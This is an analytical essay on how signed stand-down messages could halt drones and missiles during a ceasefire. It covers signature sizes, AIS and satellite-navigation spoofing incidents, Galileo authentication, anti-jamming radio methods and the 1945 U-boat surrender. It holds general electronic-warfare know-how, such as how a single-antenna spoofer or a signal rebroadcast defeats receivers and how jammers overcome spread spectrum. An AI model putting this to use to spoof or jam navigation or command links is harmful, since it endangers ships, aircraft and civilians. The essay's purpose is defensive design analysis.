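An attacker will not check an emblem if checking reveals that an attack is coming. Fainchtein and colleagues therefore require that checking an emblem under the laws of war be undetectable. D'Cunha and Vignati compare this to looking at a painted red cross, which doesn't alert anyone inside the building. A stand-down broadcast meets the requirement easily because a drone can listen and verify signatures without transmitting.

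Silence makes it harder to establish afterwards what happened. Fainchtein and colleagues distinguish between proving that an emblem was available at the time of an attack and proving that the attacker obtained or checked it. They note that stronger proof generally conflicts with undetectable checking. If one of State B's stragglers hits a fuel depot at 02:40, State A can show that a valid halt was being broadcast, but only the drone's own records could show whether it received the message.

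*A next generation protective emblem* applies the idea to autonomous weapons and physical buildings. A hospital would constantly transmit its position and a code by radar. An approaching missile would compare its position with the hospital's and use a database to check that the code was genuine. It would then send a radio query to an electronic tag at the hospital and break off its attack when the tag replied.

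This exchange is easy to detect. A missile and a hospital might communicate up to 30 seconds before impact, and the proposal lists the chance to evacuate the building as a benefit. An attacking army would see that warning as a drawback, especially since the building might turn out to be a command post. The database query could also fail under jamming. A stand-down message that carries its own signatures needs neither a database nor a reply, so it should be easier to use in battle than this emblem.

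*A next generation protective emblem* acknowledges that an emblem that can stop weapons would be more tempting to misuse than a painted one. Referring doubtful cases to a human operator doesn't fully solve this, because the attack pauses while the operator decides, and the defender can use that time to destroy the weapon. A drone with a poor link might also avoid a target without its owner learning why. The paper proposes that a neutral body, such as the International Committee of the Red Cross, issue emblems and revoke those that are misused. Revocation would help against repeat offenders, but only after a false emblem had already stopped an attack.

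### How long the signatures are

Elliptic-curve signatures are short, but a large enough quantum computer could calculate the secret key from the public one. Post-quantum schemes are designed to resist this, but their signatures are much longer. The table compares Ed25519, an elliptic-curve scheme, with the post-quantum schemes ML-DSA and Falcon. NIST, the American standards agency, published a standard for ML-DSA in 2024 and has selected Falcon for standardisation. The last column gives the size of the sample halt, which contains two signatures and 72 bytes of other content.

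| Scheme | Public key | One signature | Sample halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ed25519 | 32 bytes | 64 bytes | 200 bytes |
| Falcon-512 | 897 bytes | 666 bytes | 1,404 bytes |
| ML-DSA-44 | 1,312 bytes | 2,420 bytes | 4,912 bytes |

With ML-DSA, the halt is almost 25 times as long, which on a slow link could mean minutes instead of seconds.

The governments don't have to accept that delay yet if they can update their drones. A quantum computer built in ten years could forge new halts for old weapons that still relied on elliptic-curve keys, though today's halts will have expired by then. A missile that spends twenty years in a sealed container should therefore carry post-quantum keys from the start.

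The governments could also prepare stand-down signals in advance. For each possible start time, each government picks a random 32-byte secret, puts it through a one-way function and gives the other government the result. Both governments load both sets of results into their drones. To order a halt at 02:20, they publish their secrets for that time, and each drone puts the secrets through the function and checks that the results match those in its memory. The message would take about 70 bytes, and a quantum computer would be little help in forging it. With a possible start every five minutes, a drone would need about 18 kilobytes of stored results for each day. But the area, the weapons and the length of the halt would all have to be fixed beforehand, so a halt in an unexpected place would still need full signatures.

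## What false ship and satellite signals have done in conflict zones

A drone can check that both governments signed a halt, but it also needs its position and the time to determine whether it is inside the ceasefire area and whether the halt has begun. Drones often get both from satellites, and most civilian satellite signals carry no signature. Ships also rely on these signals, and they broadcast their positions to each other in unsigned messages. People have forged both kinds of signal in and around several wars.

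### How ships report their positions

The Automatic Identification System (AIS) is a radio broadcast that helps ships avoid collisions. According to *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues, 2026), a ship's transmitter sends out an identification number, course, speed and a position from the ship's GPS receiver every few seconds or minutes. Nearby ships plot the message on their charts, and shore stations and satellites collect it for tracking services. The International Maritime Organization requires AIS on passenger ships and on other ships above 300 gross tons.

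AIS messages have no signatures, so a receiver can't tell whether a message came from the ship whose number it carries. Anyone with a suitable transmitter can invent a ship or imitate a real one. BIMCO's *Industry Guidance on the Safe Management of Vessel Transit* (2026), written for crews passing through the Strait of Hormuz, warns that attackers have placed false ships near a vessel's course to make it turn or change speed. It tells crews to rely first on radar and what they can see.

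A forger can fake a ship's position without a transmitter, because some tracking websites accept data from volunteers. Global Fishing Watch's *Systematic Data Analysis Reveals False Vessel Tracks* describes how the organiser of simulated yacht races fed invented positions into one of these sites. The yachts appeared hundreds of miles out in the Atlantic, although the shore antennas that had supposedly received their signals have a range of about 60 miles.

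Crews also falsify the positions of their own ships. Raymaker and colleagues identified between 16 and 215 vessels under sanctions, mostly oil tankers, that were probably doing so. Switching AIS off would be simpler, but insurers and ports treat a missing signal as a warning sign.

### The false warship tracks of 2020 and 2021

In February 2021, AIS showed nine Swedish navy ships on manoeuvres in the Baltic, at positions the navy confirmed were false. Analysts at Global Fishing Watch found a pattern that distinguished the false messages from the ships' normal broadcasts, and searched a worldwide database for it. Nearly 100 naval vessels, mostly American and European, had tracks with the same pattern between August 2020 and July 2021.

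The analysts then compared the tracks with satellite images. AIS placed the USNS Bruce C. Heezen, a 100-metre American survey ship, in the North Sea on September 18, 2020. A radar image of the spot showed two much smaller fishing trawlers but no survey ship. Another image showed empty sea off Ireland where AIS had placed a British aircraft carrier and five other warships. The analysts confirmed false positions for 15 ships from seven countries. When they checked the same ships during normal broadcasts, each image showed a vessel in the right place.

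Shore stations had logged the suspect positions, but no satellite had. One station in Poland had supposedly received a position from a ship near Kiel, more than 300 miles away. The forger may therefore have inserted the data into the stations' feeds instead of transmitting it by radio. Global Fishing Watch could not establish how the positions were forged or who forged them.

On June 18 and 19, 2021, AIS ship-tracking data falsely showed the British destroyer HMS Defender and the Dutch frigate HNLMS Evertsen leaving Odesa and sailing to Sevastopol, in Russian-occupied Crimea. The War Zone's *U.S. Destroyer Shows Up Right Off Crimea On Vessel Tracking Sites* puts the false positions within two nautical miles of the Russian naval base. Euronews (2021) reported that a live webcam showed both ships still docked in Odesa, roughly 300 kilometres away.

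HMS Defender did sail past Crimea on June 23, passing about 1.8 nautical miles inside waters that Russia claims. Russia said its forces fired warning shots and dropped bombs in the ship's path. RUSI's *The UK and Russia as Aggressor and Defender* treats the false tracks and the real passage as two separate incidents, so the forgery probably did not cause the confrontation. The destroyer was broadcasting its real position on AIS that day. Global Fishing Watch points out that if it had been silent, a forger could have shown it closer to the shore or making threatening manoeuvres.

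People had time to look at a webcam in Odesa, but in the border case State A's software might have only seconds to decide whether a reported track across the border is real. The radar satellites that exposed the false warships pass over a given place in Europe only about every other day. The forger also left a recognisable pattern in the messages, which a more careful forger would avoid. Neither state should let its software start or answer an attack based on an unsigned position report.

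### How spoofing differs from jamming

Navigation satellites orbit about 20,000 kilometres above the Earth. Each one broadcasts its position and the time of sending. A receiver measures how long the signals took to arrive, and with four satellites it can calculate its latitude, longitude, height and the exact time. CANSO's *Global Navigation Satellite System Interference Jamming and Spoofing* (2026), a guide from the air traffic control industry, calls the signals vulnerable because they are extremely weak by the time they reach the ground.

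A jammed receiver loses its position, while a spoofed one seems to work normally but calculates a false position or time. Spoofing is the bigger danger for a stand-down. Designers can give a drone a rule to follow when it loses its position, but a drone with a false position will not apply that rule.

Todd Humphreys, who built the first publicly acknowledged civilian GPS spoofer in 2008, told Scientific American in *Why ships in the Strait of Hormuz can’t trust their navigation screens* that a spoofer imitates all the satellites at once from a single antenna. Genuine signals arrive from all over the sky, so a receiver with several antennas can detect a spoofer by checking whether the signals all come from the same direction.

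Humphreys dates the first spoofing seen outside tests to 2016, when Russia began using it around places Vladimir Putin visited, probably to defend against drones. Israel used it widely in 2024 against missiles. Civilian ships receive the same false signals. Raymaker and colleagues found that dozens of ships off Gaza had seemed to jump to an airport in Jordan, and that a cruise ship off Sochi had repeatedly seemed to sail in circles.

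A believable false track can do more damage than one that places a ship at an airport, which crews soon notice is wrong. In May 2025, the container ship MSC Antonia ran aground in the Red Sea after its apparent position shifted onto a straight line some distance from its real course. The ship was stuck for more than five weeks. Raymaker and colleagues found false tracks at the same latitude, to the fifth decimal place, in data from that January, so someone had probably been spoofing the area for months.

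### How many ships and aircraft have received false signals

No single count covers both ships and aircraft, and each of the available counts measures something different.

Aircraft broadcast their position and how reliable it is. When many aircraft in one area report poor reliability, interference is the likely cause. Public maps such as GPSJAM rely on these broadcasts (Barodzka, 2026, *ADS-B Data Analysis for GNSS Interference Mapping*). Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Sweden used the same broadcasts to count affected flights, and ICAO's *Infraction of the Convention on International Civil Aviation by the Russian Federation* (2025) contains their figures. The six governments also measured the interfering signals from the ground and the air, and traced them to Kaliningrad, Pskov, St Petersburg and Smolensk. The weakest interference they recorded was about ten times as powerful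 as the strongest satellite signal. According to Latvia's Civil Aviation Agency, ICAO's Assembly accepted that the interference came from Russia and found that Russia had violated the civil aviation treaty.

Raymaker and colleagues examined AIS data from more than 367,000 vessels between late November 2024 and early February 2025. They classed a position as impossible if it was on land, implied a speed above 60 knots, or was more than five kilometres from where the ship's earlier movement would have taken it. Their lower figure includes only ships with at least 70 percent impossible positions over half an hour, while their higher figure includes any ship with a single one. They then kept only the areas where many ships showed impossible positions together. This method counts spoofing rather than jamming, which usually leaves gaps in a ship's track instead of creating a false one.

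Windward, a company that sells ship-tracking data, also counts ships with disturbed positions. Its *GPS Jamming Is Now a Mainstream Maritime Threat* uses the word "jamming" for both lost and false positions, so the figures don't separate the two.

| Region | Period | Affected | Counted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baltic and nearby airspace | January 2025 | 23,438 flights | Six governments, in ICAO |
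| Baltic and nearby airspace | April 2025 | 41,282 flights (27.4 percent of the total) | Six governments, in ICAO |
| Black Sea | Late November 2024 to early February 2025 | 902 to 2,297 ships | Raymaker and colleagues |
| Gulf | June 15–18, 2025 | 972 ships a day on average | Windward |
| Gulf | First 24 hours of the Iran war, from February 28, 2026 | Nearly 1,100 ships | Windward |
| Gulf | March 7, 2026 | More than 1,650 ships | Windward |

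The Baltic total for the first four months of 2025 was 122,607 flights, with repeat trips by the same aircraft counted separately. Most of these flights were probably not spoofed. The six governments separately identified 293 flights with false positions from a spoofer near Rostov, in southern Russia, over four months.

The lower Black Sea figure is more reliable, since a single bad position can have a cause other than spoofing. The choice of threshold matters a great deal, as in the Gulf of Mexico the stricter one gave 13 ships and the looser one 1,196. But the method misses displacements under five kilometres and episodes under half an hour, so even the higher figure may leave out some spoofed ships.

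Windward also reports about 978,000 "events" worldwide in the first quarter of 2026, 98 percent of them in the Gulf. One ship can account for many events, so the daily ship counts are a better guide to the scale. They suggest that the Gulf was already badly affected in June 2025 and the war made it worse by perhaps half or two thirds.

The evidence for the Baltic and the Black Sea in late 2026 comes mainly from maps. BlackSeaNews' *Від Балтійського до Чорного моря* (2026) describes interference along almost all of NATO's eastern border on November 3. Katola's *GPS jamming hits northern Europe in two big November waves* (2026) reports a map for November 22 with areas over the Baltic where more than 10 percent of aircraft had trouble. A Finnair flight had to break off its approach to Kuopio, in Finland, and land from another direction. A Danish naval officer pointed mostly to Russia as the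 source of the interference over Stockholm, while an analyst blamed a ship that had switched off its tracker. If interference from such a ship made a halt fail, the two governments might never find out whose ship it was.

### What Galileo's signatures protect

OSNMA, the service that authenticates Galileo's satellite signals with TESLA's delayed keys, began operating on July 24, 2025. A receiver with suitable software and Galileo's public key can use it to check that the data in a signal came from Galileo and wasn't altered. Since December 2025, new trucks and buses in the EU have had to carry a driving-time recorder that supports OSNMA, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026). The centre acknowledges that OSNMA doesn't prevent spoofing or protect against jamming, though it helps a receiver identify data that isn't authentic.

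OSNMA authenticates what a satellite sent but not how long the signal took to arrive. Someone can pick up genuine signals and rebroadcast them, and the data will pass every check. The receiver will then calculate the position of the antenna that picked up the signals instead of its own, and its clock will be slow by the length of the delay.

Old recordings are harder to pass off as current, because an OSNMA receiver compares the time in the signal with its own clock and rejects the signal if the difference is large. But *Practical Spoofing Attacks against Galileo OSNMA with Time-Synchronization Manipulation* (2025) shows that this protection can fail if an attacker has already shifted the receiver's clock. A drone that sets its clock from satellite signals uses that same clock to check them, which is another reason to give drones a clock that doesn't depend on satellites.

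Galileo is also preparing a service that authenticates the signal used to measure distance. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway* explains that the satellites will encrypt one of their signals, and users will download encrypted parts of its code. OSNMA keys published later will decrypt those parts, so a receiver can then check the signal it measured. A forger could not produce the signal's encrypted code in advance, although a fast rebroadcast of the real signal might still cause errors. A drone would have to load the files before take-off or download them in flight.

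Armies use their own encrypted satellite signals, which are much harder to imitate than civilian ones. But many cheap drones use civilian receivers, and encryption alone doesn't stop an enemy from jamming signals or rebroadcasting them.

### A genuine halt in the wrong place

If stop messages were as open as AIS, anyone with a transmitter could halt a fleet. The two signatures on a joint halt prevent that, but the drone compares the signed text with its own position, and an attacker who can't change the text may be able to falsify the position the drone calculates by spoofing satellite signals.

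Suppose the two governments sign the sample halt, which covers a strip reaching 30 kilometres to either side of the border. One of State A's drones is flying to an airfield 200 kilometres to the south, outside the strip. If State B's spoofer makes the drone calculate a position inside the strip, and the drone receives the halt, it will break off its attack just as it would for a false stop, even though both signatures are genuine.

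The opposite error creates a straggler. One of State B's drones is five kilometres from the border when State A's spoofer, which protects a fuel depot, shifts the drone's apparent position 40 kilometres away from the border. The drone calculates that it is outside the strip. If it also works out its target's position from its own, it will place the target outside the strip too and keep attacking after the grace period ends at 02:30. State A will see a violation that its own spoofer caused, and State B will have no innocent explanation unless it recovers the drone's records.

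Under the rule borrowed from emergency alerts, a drone that has lost satellite navigation acts as if it is inside the area. This rule also needs a limit, because otherwise State B could stop drones far to the south by jamming their navigation and relaying the genuine halt to them. The drone should instead work out whether it could have reached the strip since its last trustworthy position. If that position, recorded twenty minutes ago, was 150 kilometres from the strip, and the drone flies at no more than 120 kilometres an hour, it has covered at most 40 kilometres and can ignore the halt.

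Drones can use the same tests as the analysts who study ships. A drone should reject a position it could only have reached at an impossible speed, and a group of drones should reject their positions if they all seem to have jumped to the same point. These tests would miss a slow drift of a few kilometres, so the codebook should include a margin. For example, drones could stop if they appear to be within 35 kilometres of the border, while only attacks within 30 kilometres would count as violations.

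A drone can also navigate without satellites by comparing the ground below with stored images or by using other radio signals. Scientific American describes a laboratory at Ohio State University that guided a drone to within a metre using only signals from mobile phone masts, and a ground vehicle to within a few metres over nearly five kilometres while GPS was jammed. Near a front line, though, the masts may have no power, or the enemy may jam their signals too.

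### A genuine halt at the wrong time

Spoofing can change a clock as well as a position. ICAO (2026) lists the aircraft clock among the systems that spoofing has disrupted, and IATA, the airlines' trade association, notes that the data link between controllers and pilots also uses GPS time.

The sample halt begins at 02:20 UTC. A drone whose clock is 15 minutes slow will keep attacking until 02:35, five minutes after the grace period ends. If the order arrives at 02:15, a drone whose clock is three hours fast will read the time as 05:15, treat the halt as expired and never stop. A drone whose clock is one hour fast will end the halt at 03:20. It won't resume its attack then, because the message requires a new order from its own command, but its software will no longer block such an order.

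False time is an easier problem to solve than false position. An ordinary quartz clock gains or loses about two seconds a day, so a drone that flies for an hour doesn't need satellite time. Even a weapon that waits in the field for a month would be only about a minute out, well within the ten-minute grace period. But the crew must set the clock correctly before launch. If a whole base takes its time from a spoofed receiver, every drone it launches will have the same error, so the base should compare several time sources.

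The sample message forbids jamming the stand-down channel but doesn't mention satellite navigation. It should also require both sides to switch off their spoofers and satellite jammers in and around the strip when the halt begins. Both governments would dislike this, because the same transmitters protect them from stragglers. Windward reports that Russia interferes with navigation at all its oil export ports to deter drone attacks. A government that relies on this kind of defence may refuse to drop it for a halt it expects to fail. One compromise would be to allow jamming but not spoofing, since a jammed drone can at least detect that it has lost its position and follow the agreed rule.

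## Getting the signal through jamming to weapons already launched

A drone can't obey a halt it never receives, even if it has the right time and position. Suppose State A and State B finish signing the sample message at 02:15, leaving five minutes to get it to the drones already fighting along the border.

### Which weapons a message can still reach

A halt signal can stop a launched weapon only if the weapon has a receiver that is switched on and software that acts on the signal. The table shows what is usual for each type of weapon, although models differ.

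| Weapon | Link after launch | Who could deliver a halt |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that a pilot steers by radio | Radio, often jammed | Either side, if the drone has a stand-down receiver |
| Drone that a pilot steers through a fibre-optic cable | The cable | Its own operator |
| Drone that guides itself in the last phase | Radio until the software locks on to a target | Either side, if the receiver stays on after that |
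| Cruise missile | A satellite link on some models, none on many | Its owner, on the models with a link |
| Ballistic missile | Usually none | Nobody |
| Submarine | Very-low-frequency radio near the surface | Its own navy, slowly |
| Mine | Usually none | Usually nobody |

Jamming in Ukraine has pushed both armies towards weapons that depend less on radio. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reports that drones trailing a fibre-optic cable now make up 70 percent of those that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. State A could stop such a drone at once through its cable, however heavy the jamming. State B could not reach it unless State A added a radio receiver, which the drone does not otherwise need. Stopping a fleet of cable drones would therefore require a relayed request, or a joint halt that each side passes to its own operators.

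Other drones carry on without a link. 24 Kanal, a Ukrainian news channel, reported in August 2026 that Ukraine was increasingly using drones that can complete an attack after Russian jamming cuts off the operator. *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (Murdoch, 2026) describes how Russia has fitted some of its long-range Geran drones with stored images of the terrain, which they use to navigate when Ukraine jams satellite signals. Such a drone is hard to spoof, so it could determine whether it was inside the ceasefire area. But if it needs no external signals, its designers may leave out the receiver to save money and weight.

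Satellite links can fail too. In October 2026, Starlink disruptions threatened Ukraine's progress in shooting down jet-powered drones, as Euronews reported in *Ukraine improves jet-powered drone interception rates, but Starlink disruptions threaten progress* (2026).

Submarines are slow to reach because seawater blocks most radio. Very-low-frequency signals penetrate roughly 20 metres and carry at most a few hundred bits a second. Lower frequencies go much deeper but take minutes to deliver a few letters, which is enough to call a submarine up to a depth where it can receive the full order.

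The governments have to plan around the flight time of any weapon that nobody can reach after launch. A ballistic missile launched just before 02:20 lands a few minutes later, inside the grace period. A long-range drone with no receiver that took off at 02:00 on a two-hour flight will strike at 04:00, long after other attacks have stopped. The codebook could require each side to stop launching such weapons well in advance, or to tell the enemy the number and routes of those already in the air so that it can shoot them down. Sharing this information would be painful for the weapons' owner, but it would give the enemy less reason to treat a late strike as cheating.

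### How spread spectrum resists jamming

Most jam-resistant radios use spread spectrum, which spreads a message over far more bandwidth than it needs. One version replaces each bit with a rapid pattern of pluses and minuses called chips. The transmitter sends a secret pattern of, say, 128 chips for a 1, and the same pattern with every sign reversed for a 0. The receiver multiplies the incoming signal by the pattern, chip by chip, and adds up the results. The genuine signal adds up to 128 or −128, while random noise of the same strength mostly cancels out and adds up to only about 11. To drown out the bit, a jammer therefore needs roughly 128 times the power it would need against an ordinary signal.

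A jammer can cancel that gain if it is much closer to the drone than the transmitter is. Radio power falls with the square of the distance in open air, so a jammer two kilometres from the drone roughly cancels a gain of 128 for an equally powerful transmitter 22 kilometres away. Longer patterns increase the gain but slow the message. Typical systems have gains of between 100 and a million, according to Pöpper, Strasser and Čapkun in *Jamming-resistant Broadcast Communication without Shared Keys*.

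The other common version is frequency hopping, in which the sender and receiver jump between channels on a secret schedule. Without the schedule, a jammer has to spread its power over all the channels or guess which one the signal will use next.

Both versions lose their gain if the jammer learns the secret, because it can then send noise in the same pattern or follow the hops. Baird, Bahn and colleagues, in *keyless jam resistance*, give the example of civilian GPS, whose satellites can't use a secret pattern because every user on Earth would need to know it. Ordinary spread spectrum has no equivalent of a public key, so anyone who can receive the signal can also jam it.

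State A can use its own secret patterns to send the joint halt to its own drones. But if State B's transmitters also have to reach those drones, State B needs the pattern they listen for. State A could limit the danger of sharing it by setting aside a separate pattern for stand-down messages. State B could then use the pattern to jam only the order that stops drones from attacking State B, and it would have little reason to do so, except perhaps to make State A look as if it had cheated. The greater danger is that an armed group that wanted the war to continue could capture one of the thousands of drones carrying the pattern, extract the pattern and jam the channel for everybody.

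### Sending without a shared secret

Between 2008 and 2010, Mario Strasser, Christina Pöpper, Srdjan Čapkun and colleagues developed methods that resist jamming without a shared secret. In their first method, uncoordinated frequency hopping, the sender splits the message into short packets, and the sender and receiver each switch channels at random. Occasionally they land on the same channel and a packet gets through. The sender repeats the packets until the receiver has them all.

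Sending the halt without a shared hopping schedule is slow. Suppose the sample halt takes ten packets and there are 200 channels. A receiver catches one packet in 200. Because many of its catches will be repeats, it needs about 29 of them on average to collect all ten. That takes nearly 5,900 hops, or about six seconds at 1,000 hops a second. Two radios with a shared schedule would finish in a hundredth of a second. If a jammer blocks a fifth of the channels at random, the average time rises from six seconds to seven and a half.

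Later researchers agree that the method is slow. *RIS-Jamming* (2023) credits Strasser and colleagues with avoiding a circular problem, in which two radios need a shared secret to resist jamming but can't exchange one while being jammed. It adds that the radios establish the secret much more slowly this way. Pecina, Mohammadi and Pöpper, in *Zero-Communication Seed Establishment for Anti-Jamming Techniques*, also warn of significant delays under deliberate jamming. For a stand-down, a six-second delay hardly matters, since the message is short and the drone doesn't need to answer.

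Wiese and Papadimitratos (2015) raise a more basic objection in *Frequency hopping does not increase anti-jamming resilience of wireless channels*. They proved that, without a shared secret, hopping is no more resistant to jamming than staying on one channel, although it can carry more data. If the jammer can shut down each of the channels, hopping between them doesn't help. The two results probably differ because they make different assumptions about the jammer. In the proof, a strong enough jammer can imitate the sender so well that the receiver can't tell which message is real, but a drone that checks signatures can reject the imitations. Even then, no hopping scheme will beat a jammer with enough power to cover every channel.

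The second method is uncoordinated spread spectrum, which Pöpper and colleagues designed for broadcasts to many receivers, some of them hostile. Their example is a government warning the public of an attack. It works as follows:

1. Everyone, including the enemy, knows a set of perhaps 100 patterns.
2. The sender signs the message, picks one pattern at random and broadcasts the message in it. It then repeats the message with a new random pattern each time.
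3. The receiver records the channel for long enough to capture one whole message.
4. It tries each pattern at each possible starting point in the recording until one of them produces readable bits.
5. It checks the signature, and if the check fails, it keeps searching.

This works because the receiver has more time than the jammer. A short message lasts about a hundred microseconds, and the jammer has to identify the pattern before the message ends, while the receiver can search its recording for several seconds. A jammer that rebroadcasts the signal it receives has to be almost on the straight line between sender and receiver, because its copy must arrive within one chip of the original, the time a radio signal takes to travel about three metres.

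Pöpper and colleagues built a prototype from two software-controlled radios and two laptops, five metres apart in a room. With 100 patterns and 128 chips per bit, the laptop took less than 20 seconds to receive and decode a message of up to 2,048 bits, which is long enough for the 1,600-bit sample halt. The researchers expected purpose-built receivers to be 10 to 1,000 times faster.

The time needed to reach every drone grows much more slowly than the number of drones. If the jammer blocks 80 percent of transmissions and each decoding attempt takes two seconds, the formula gives an average of about 27 seconds for all of ten drones to receive the message, and about 68 seconds for all of 1,000.

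But the safety margin has shrunk since 2009. Pöpper and colleagues calculated that a jammer would need about 20 trillion operations a second to identify one pattern out of ten in time, and about 2,000 trillion to identify one out of 1,000. A single high-end AI chip can now perform more than 1,000 trillion simple operations a second. The drones could use a larger set of patterns, but their search time would grow in proportion. Their processors have also improved, but a jammer on a truck can always carry more computing power than a small drone.

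### How long the message takes

Signature length matters a great deal at 100 bits per second, a plausible speed for a very robust link or a submarine broadcast. An Ed25519 signature of 512 bits takes about five seconds to send, while a post-quantum ML-DSA-44 signature of 19,360 bits takes three minutes and 14 seconds. The complete sample halt, which carries two signatures, takes 16 seconds with Ed25519 and more than six and a half minutes with ML-DSA-44. During the ten-minute grace period, a transmitter could send the Ed25519 version 37 times and the ML-DSA-44 version once.

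A long message also gives the jammer more chances to corrupt it. Suppose a burst of jamming has a 5 percent chance of ruining any given second of the transmission. The short halt gets through 44 percent of the time, so a few repeats are enough. The long one would get through less than once in 500 million attempts. Engineers would add error correction or split the message into packets that a drone can collect in any order, and either would improve those odds enormously. But both add bits to a message that already takes too long to send in a battle that lasts minutes.

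### Stragglers among 1,000 weapons

Suppose the two governments send the halt ten times to 1,000 weapons, and each weapon has an even chance of missing each transmission. If the losses are independent, as in repeated tosses of a coin, the chance that a weapon misses all ten is

(1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024

The expected number of stragglers is 1,000 divided by 1,024, or about one. The chance of at least one is 62 percent, so even a halt that works well will probably leave somebody under attack. Ten more transmissions would reduce the expected number to about one per thousand halts.

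Jamming breaks the assumption that misses are independent. If 100 of the weapons are in a valley beside a powerful jammer and miss every transmission, while the other 900 have a 44 percent chance of missing each one, weapons still miss half the transmissions on average. But there are now about 100 weapons that haven't received the signal instead of one, and further repeats won't reach them. A town in that valley could also face all of them at once.

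Losses can also affect all the weapons together. Pöpper and colleagues point out that receivers listening to the same transmissions in similar positions suffer the same losses. If all 1,000 weapons miss the same transmissions and each transmission still has an even chance of getting through, the average remains about one straggler per halt. But there would be no stragglers in 1,023 halts out of 1,024, and in the remaining one, all 1,000 of one government's weapons would fight on after the other government's had stopped.

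The copies therefore need to travel by different routes and on different frequencies. Any drone that has received the halt order could also pass it on, because the signatures prove the order is genuine no matter who transmits it. In a joint halt, State A's drones could pass the order to State B's drones a few hundred metres away, closer than any jammer.

But the most effective step is to switch off the jammers. The two governments that have just signed the halt own nearly all of them and can usually reach the crews by cable or telephone. Neither army will want to do this before the shooting stops, because its jammers are holding off the other's drones. Nor can they leave one channel permanently unjammed, since enemy pilots would start to use it. The codebook could instead require all jammers to leave the stand-down channel clear for 20 seconds every five minutes, long enough to send the short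 halt once. A pilot can't steer a drone with so little airtime, although he could send it a new target. A third party or a disobedient brigade could still jam the channel, which is the threat that uncoordinated methods handle best.

### Strike leases and the meaning of silence

A strike lease removes the need to deliver a stop order. Suppose State A broadcasts a renewal every minute, and each renewal lets its drones attack for the next ten minutes. To stop them, State A stops broadcasting renewals. If it sends the last one at 02:12, every lease has lapsed by 02:22, including those of drones that have heard nothing since take-off. Only State A's own drones need to read the renewals, so State A can use its secret patterns to protect the renewals from jamming. Each renewal could be little more than a 16-byte TESLA code, which takes about a second to send at 100 bits per second.

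A jammer can also produce silence. If silence means stop, State B can disarm State A's fleet by jamming the renewals for ten minutes. If the drones continue when they hear nothing, the jamming that cuts them off also keeps the ceasefire order from reaching them.

Both halves of this dilemma have appeared in Ukraine. When jammed, some Russian drones turn back to the last place where they had a stable signal. In *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (Laichter and Moroziuk, 2026), a Ukrainian officer says his unit jams such a drone until it turns back, stops jamming until it comes forward again, and repeats this until the drone runs out of fuel. For a time, the unit also sent drones false commands to disconnect from their operator and reconnect, which made them lose the link and fall to the ground.

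Shahed attack drones do the opposite and normally keep searching for a target after losing remote guidance, until their fuel runs out, according to Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president. He said that Russia used a different program in its attack on Kyiv on December 2, 2026. By his account, Ukrainian jamming cut off both satellite navigation and radio control, so the drones relied on their own guidance and struck essentially at random. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically* (2026) reported that nine people died and 47 were injured. Beskrestnov's explanation comes from one side and was given on the day of the attack. If it is right, a stop order sent over the normal control link would not have reached those drones either.

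A shorter lease brings a faster ceasefire but makes the fleet easier to disarm by jamming. If the lease lasts one minute, a single minute of jamming is enough. A two-hour lease is very hard to defeat this way, but it is too long to help in the border case. For a small drone that can fly for 20 minutes, the battery already works as a lease, because the drone must come down whatever signals it receives. Leases would be most useful for weapons that can wait for hours or months before attacking, such as long-range drones and mines.

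States have sometimes decided that a weapon should stop by default if its owner loses control of it or sends no order to continue. The Hague Convention of 1907 on naval mines bans drifting contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after whoever laid them loses control. From the late 1950s, American nuclear bombers that took off on an alert flew only to a set point and turned back unless they received a coded order to continue. In both cases, the owner feared an unwanted attack more than a failed one. An army fighting a drone battle would usually fear a failed attack more, so it would probably refuse a short lease.

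One partial solution is to apply the lease only to the choice of new targets. A drone that lost its link could finish the attack a person had assigned to it but could not look for another target. Some drones could still attack after the stand-down signal, but each could do so only once, on a target its owner already knew about.

The other is to distinguish between a quiet channel and a noisy one. A jammer can't easily block a signal without adding noise to the channel. Drones could therefore stop when the channel is quiet and no renewal arrives, but continue when they detect jamming. State B could then no longer disarm them with a jammer. After a genuine agreement, both sides would switch off their jammers and let the leases lapse. However, a low-flying drone behind a hill would also receive no signal, so its owner would lose some attacks by accident. Anyone who wanted to wreck the ceasefire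 could also do so by keeping one jammer running.

### The surrender order to U-boats at sea

A stop order can take a long time to arrive even when the sender wants every weapon to stop, as Germany found in May 1945 with its submarines scattered across the Atlantic. On the afternoon of May 4, Admiral Dönitz, who had succeeded Hitler, ordered all U-boats to stop fighting and return to base. According to Britain's official naval history, quoted in Hoheisel and Huxmann (2000), 45 were then in the Atlantic. Many crews did not receive the order, and some that received it ignored it.

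Submarines were especially hard to reach by then. Boats fitted with the snorkel, a breathing tube for the engines, stayed submerged for weeks to avoid aircraft, and one reported 50 days without surfacing. ibiblio's *New Challenge*, a chapter from an American history based on decoded U-boat messages, notes that staying submerged so long made radio communication a new problem.

The orders also contradicted each other. Between May 1 and May 3, headquarters repeatedly assured the crews that the battle was continuing, and then the ceasefire order came on May 4. At 01:34 on May 5, an order went out for boats in German and Danish ports to sink themselves, and eight minutes later another message forbade it. Crews sank 87 submarines that day anyway, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Victory in Europe*. Some may have acted before the cancellation arrived, and others may have preferred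 the first order. An order for a drone to destroy itself would be just as hard to reverse.

U-boats kept attacking after the ceasefire order. On May 5, U-853 sank the American freighter Black Point off Rhode Island. American ships sank the submarine with its whole crew the next day, so no survivor could say whether it had received the order. Two more merchant ships were sunk off Scotland on May 7 or 8. U-234, in the mid-North Atlantic, did not receive its surrender order until May 10, two days after the surrender took effect, according to War History Online's *Last of the German Troops to Surrender*.

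U-977 received the ceasefire order on time, but its captain didn't believe it. The boat had left Norway on May 2 and picked up the message on May 4, according to the Deutsches U-Boot-Museum's *The last Voyage*. In an account published by the Naval Historical Society of Australia, the captain recalls deciding that "it was probably an enemy trap" and that the enemy must have decoded the German cipher. Dönitz had told the crew that they would never surrender. Another signal the next day seemed just as false to him. In a third, the Allies ordered U-boats to surface and hoist blue or white flags. U-977 sailed to Argentina, which interned it.

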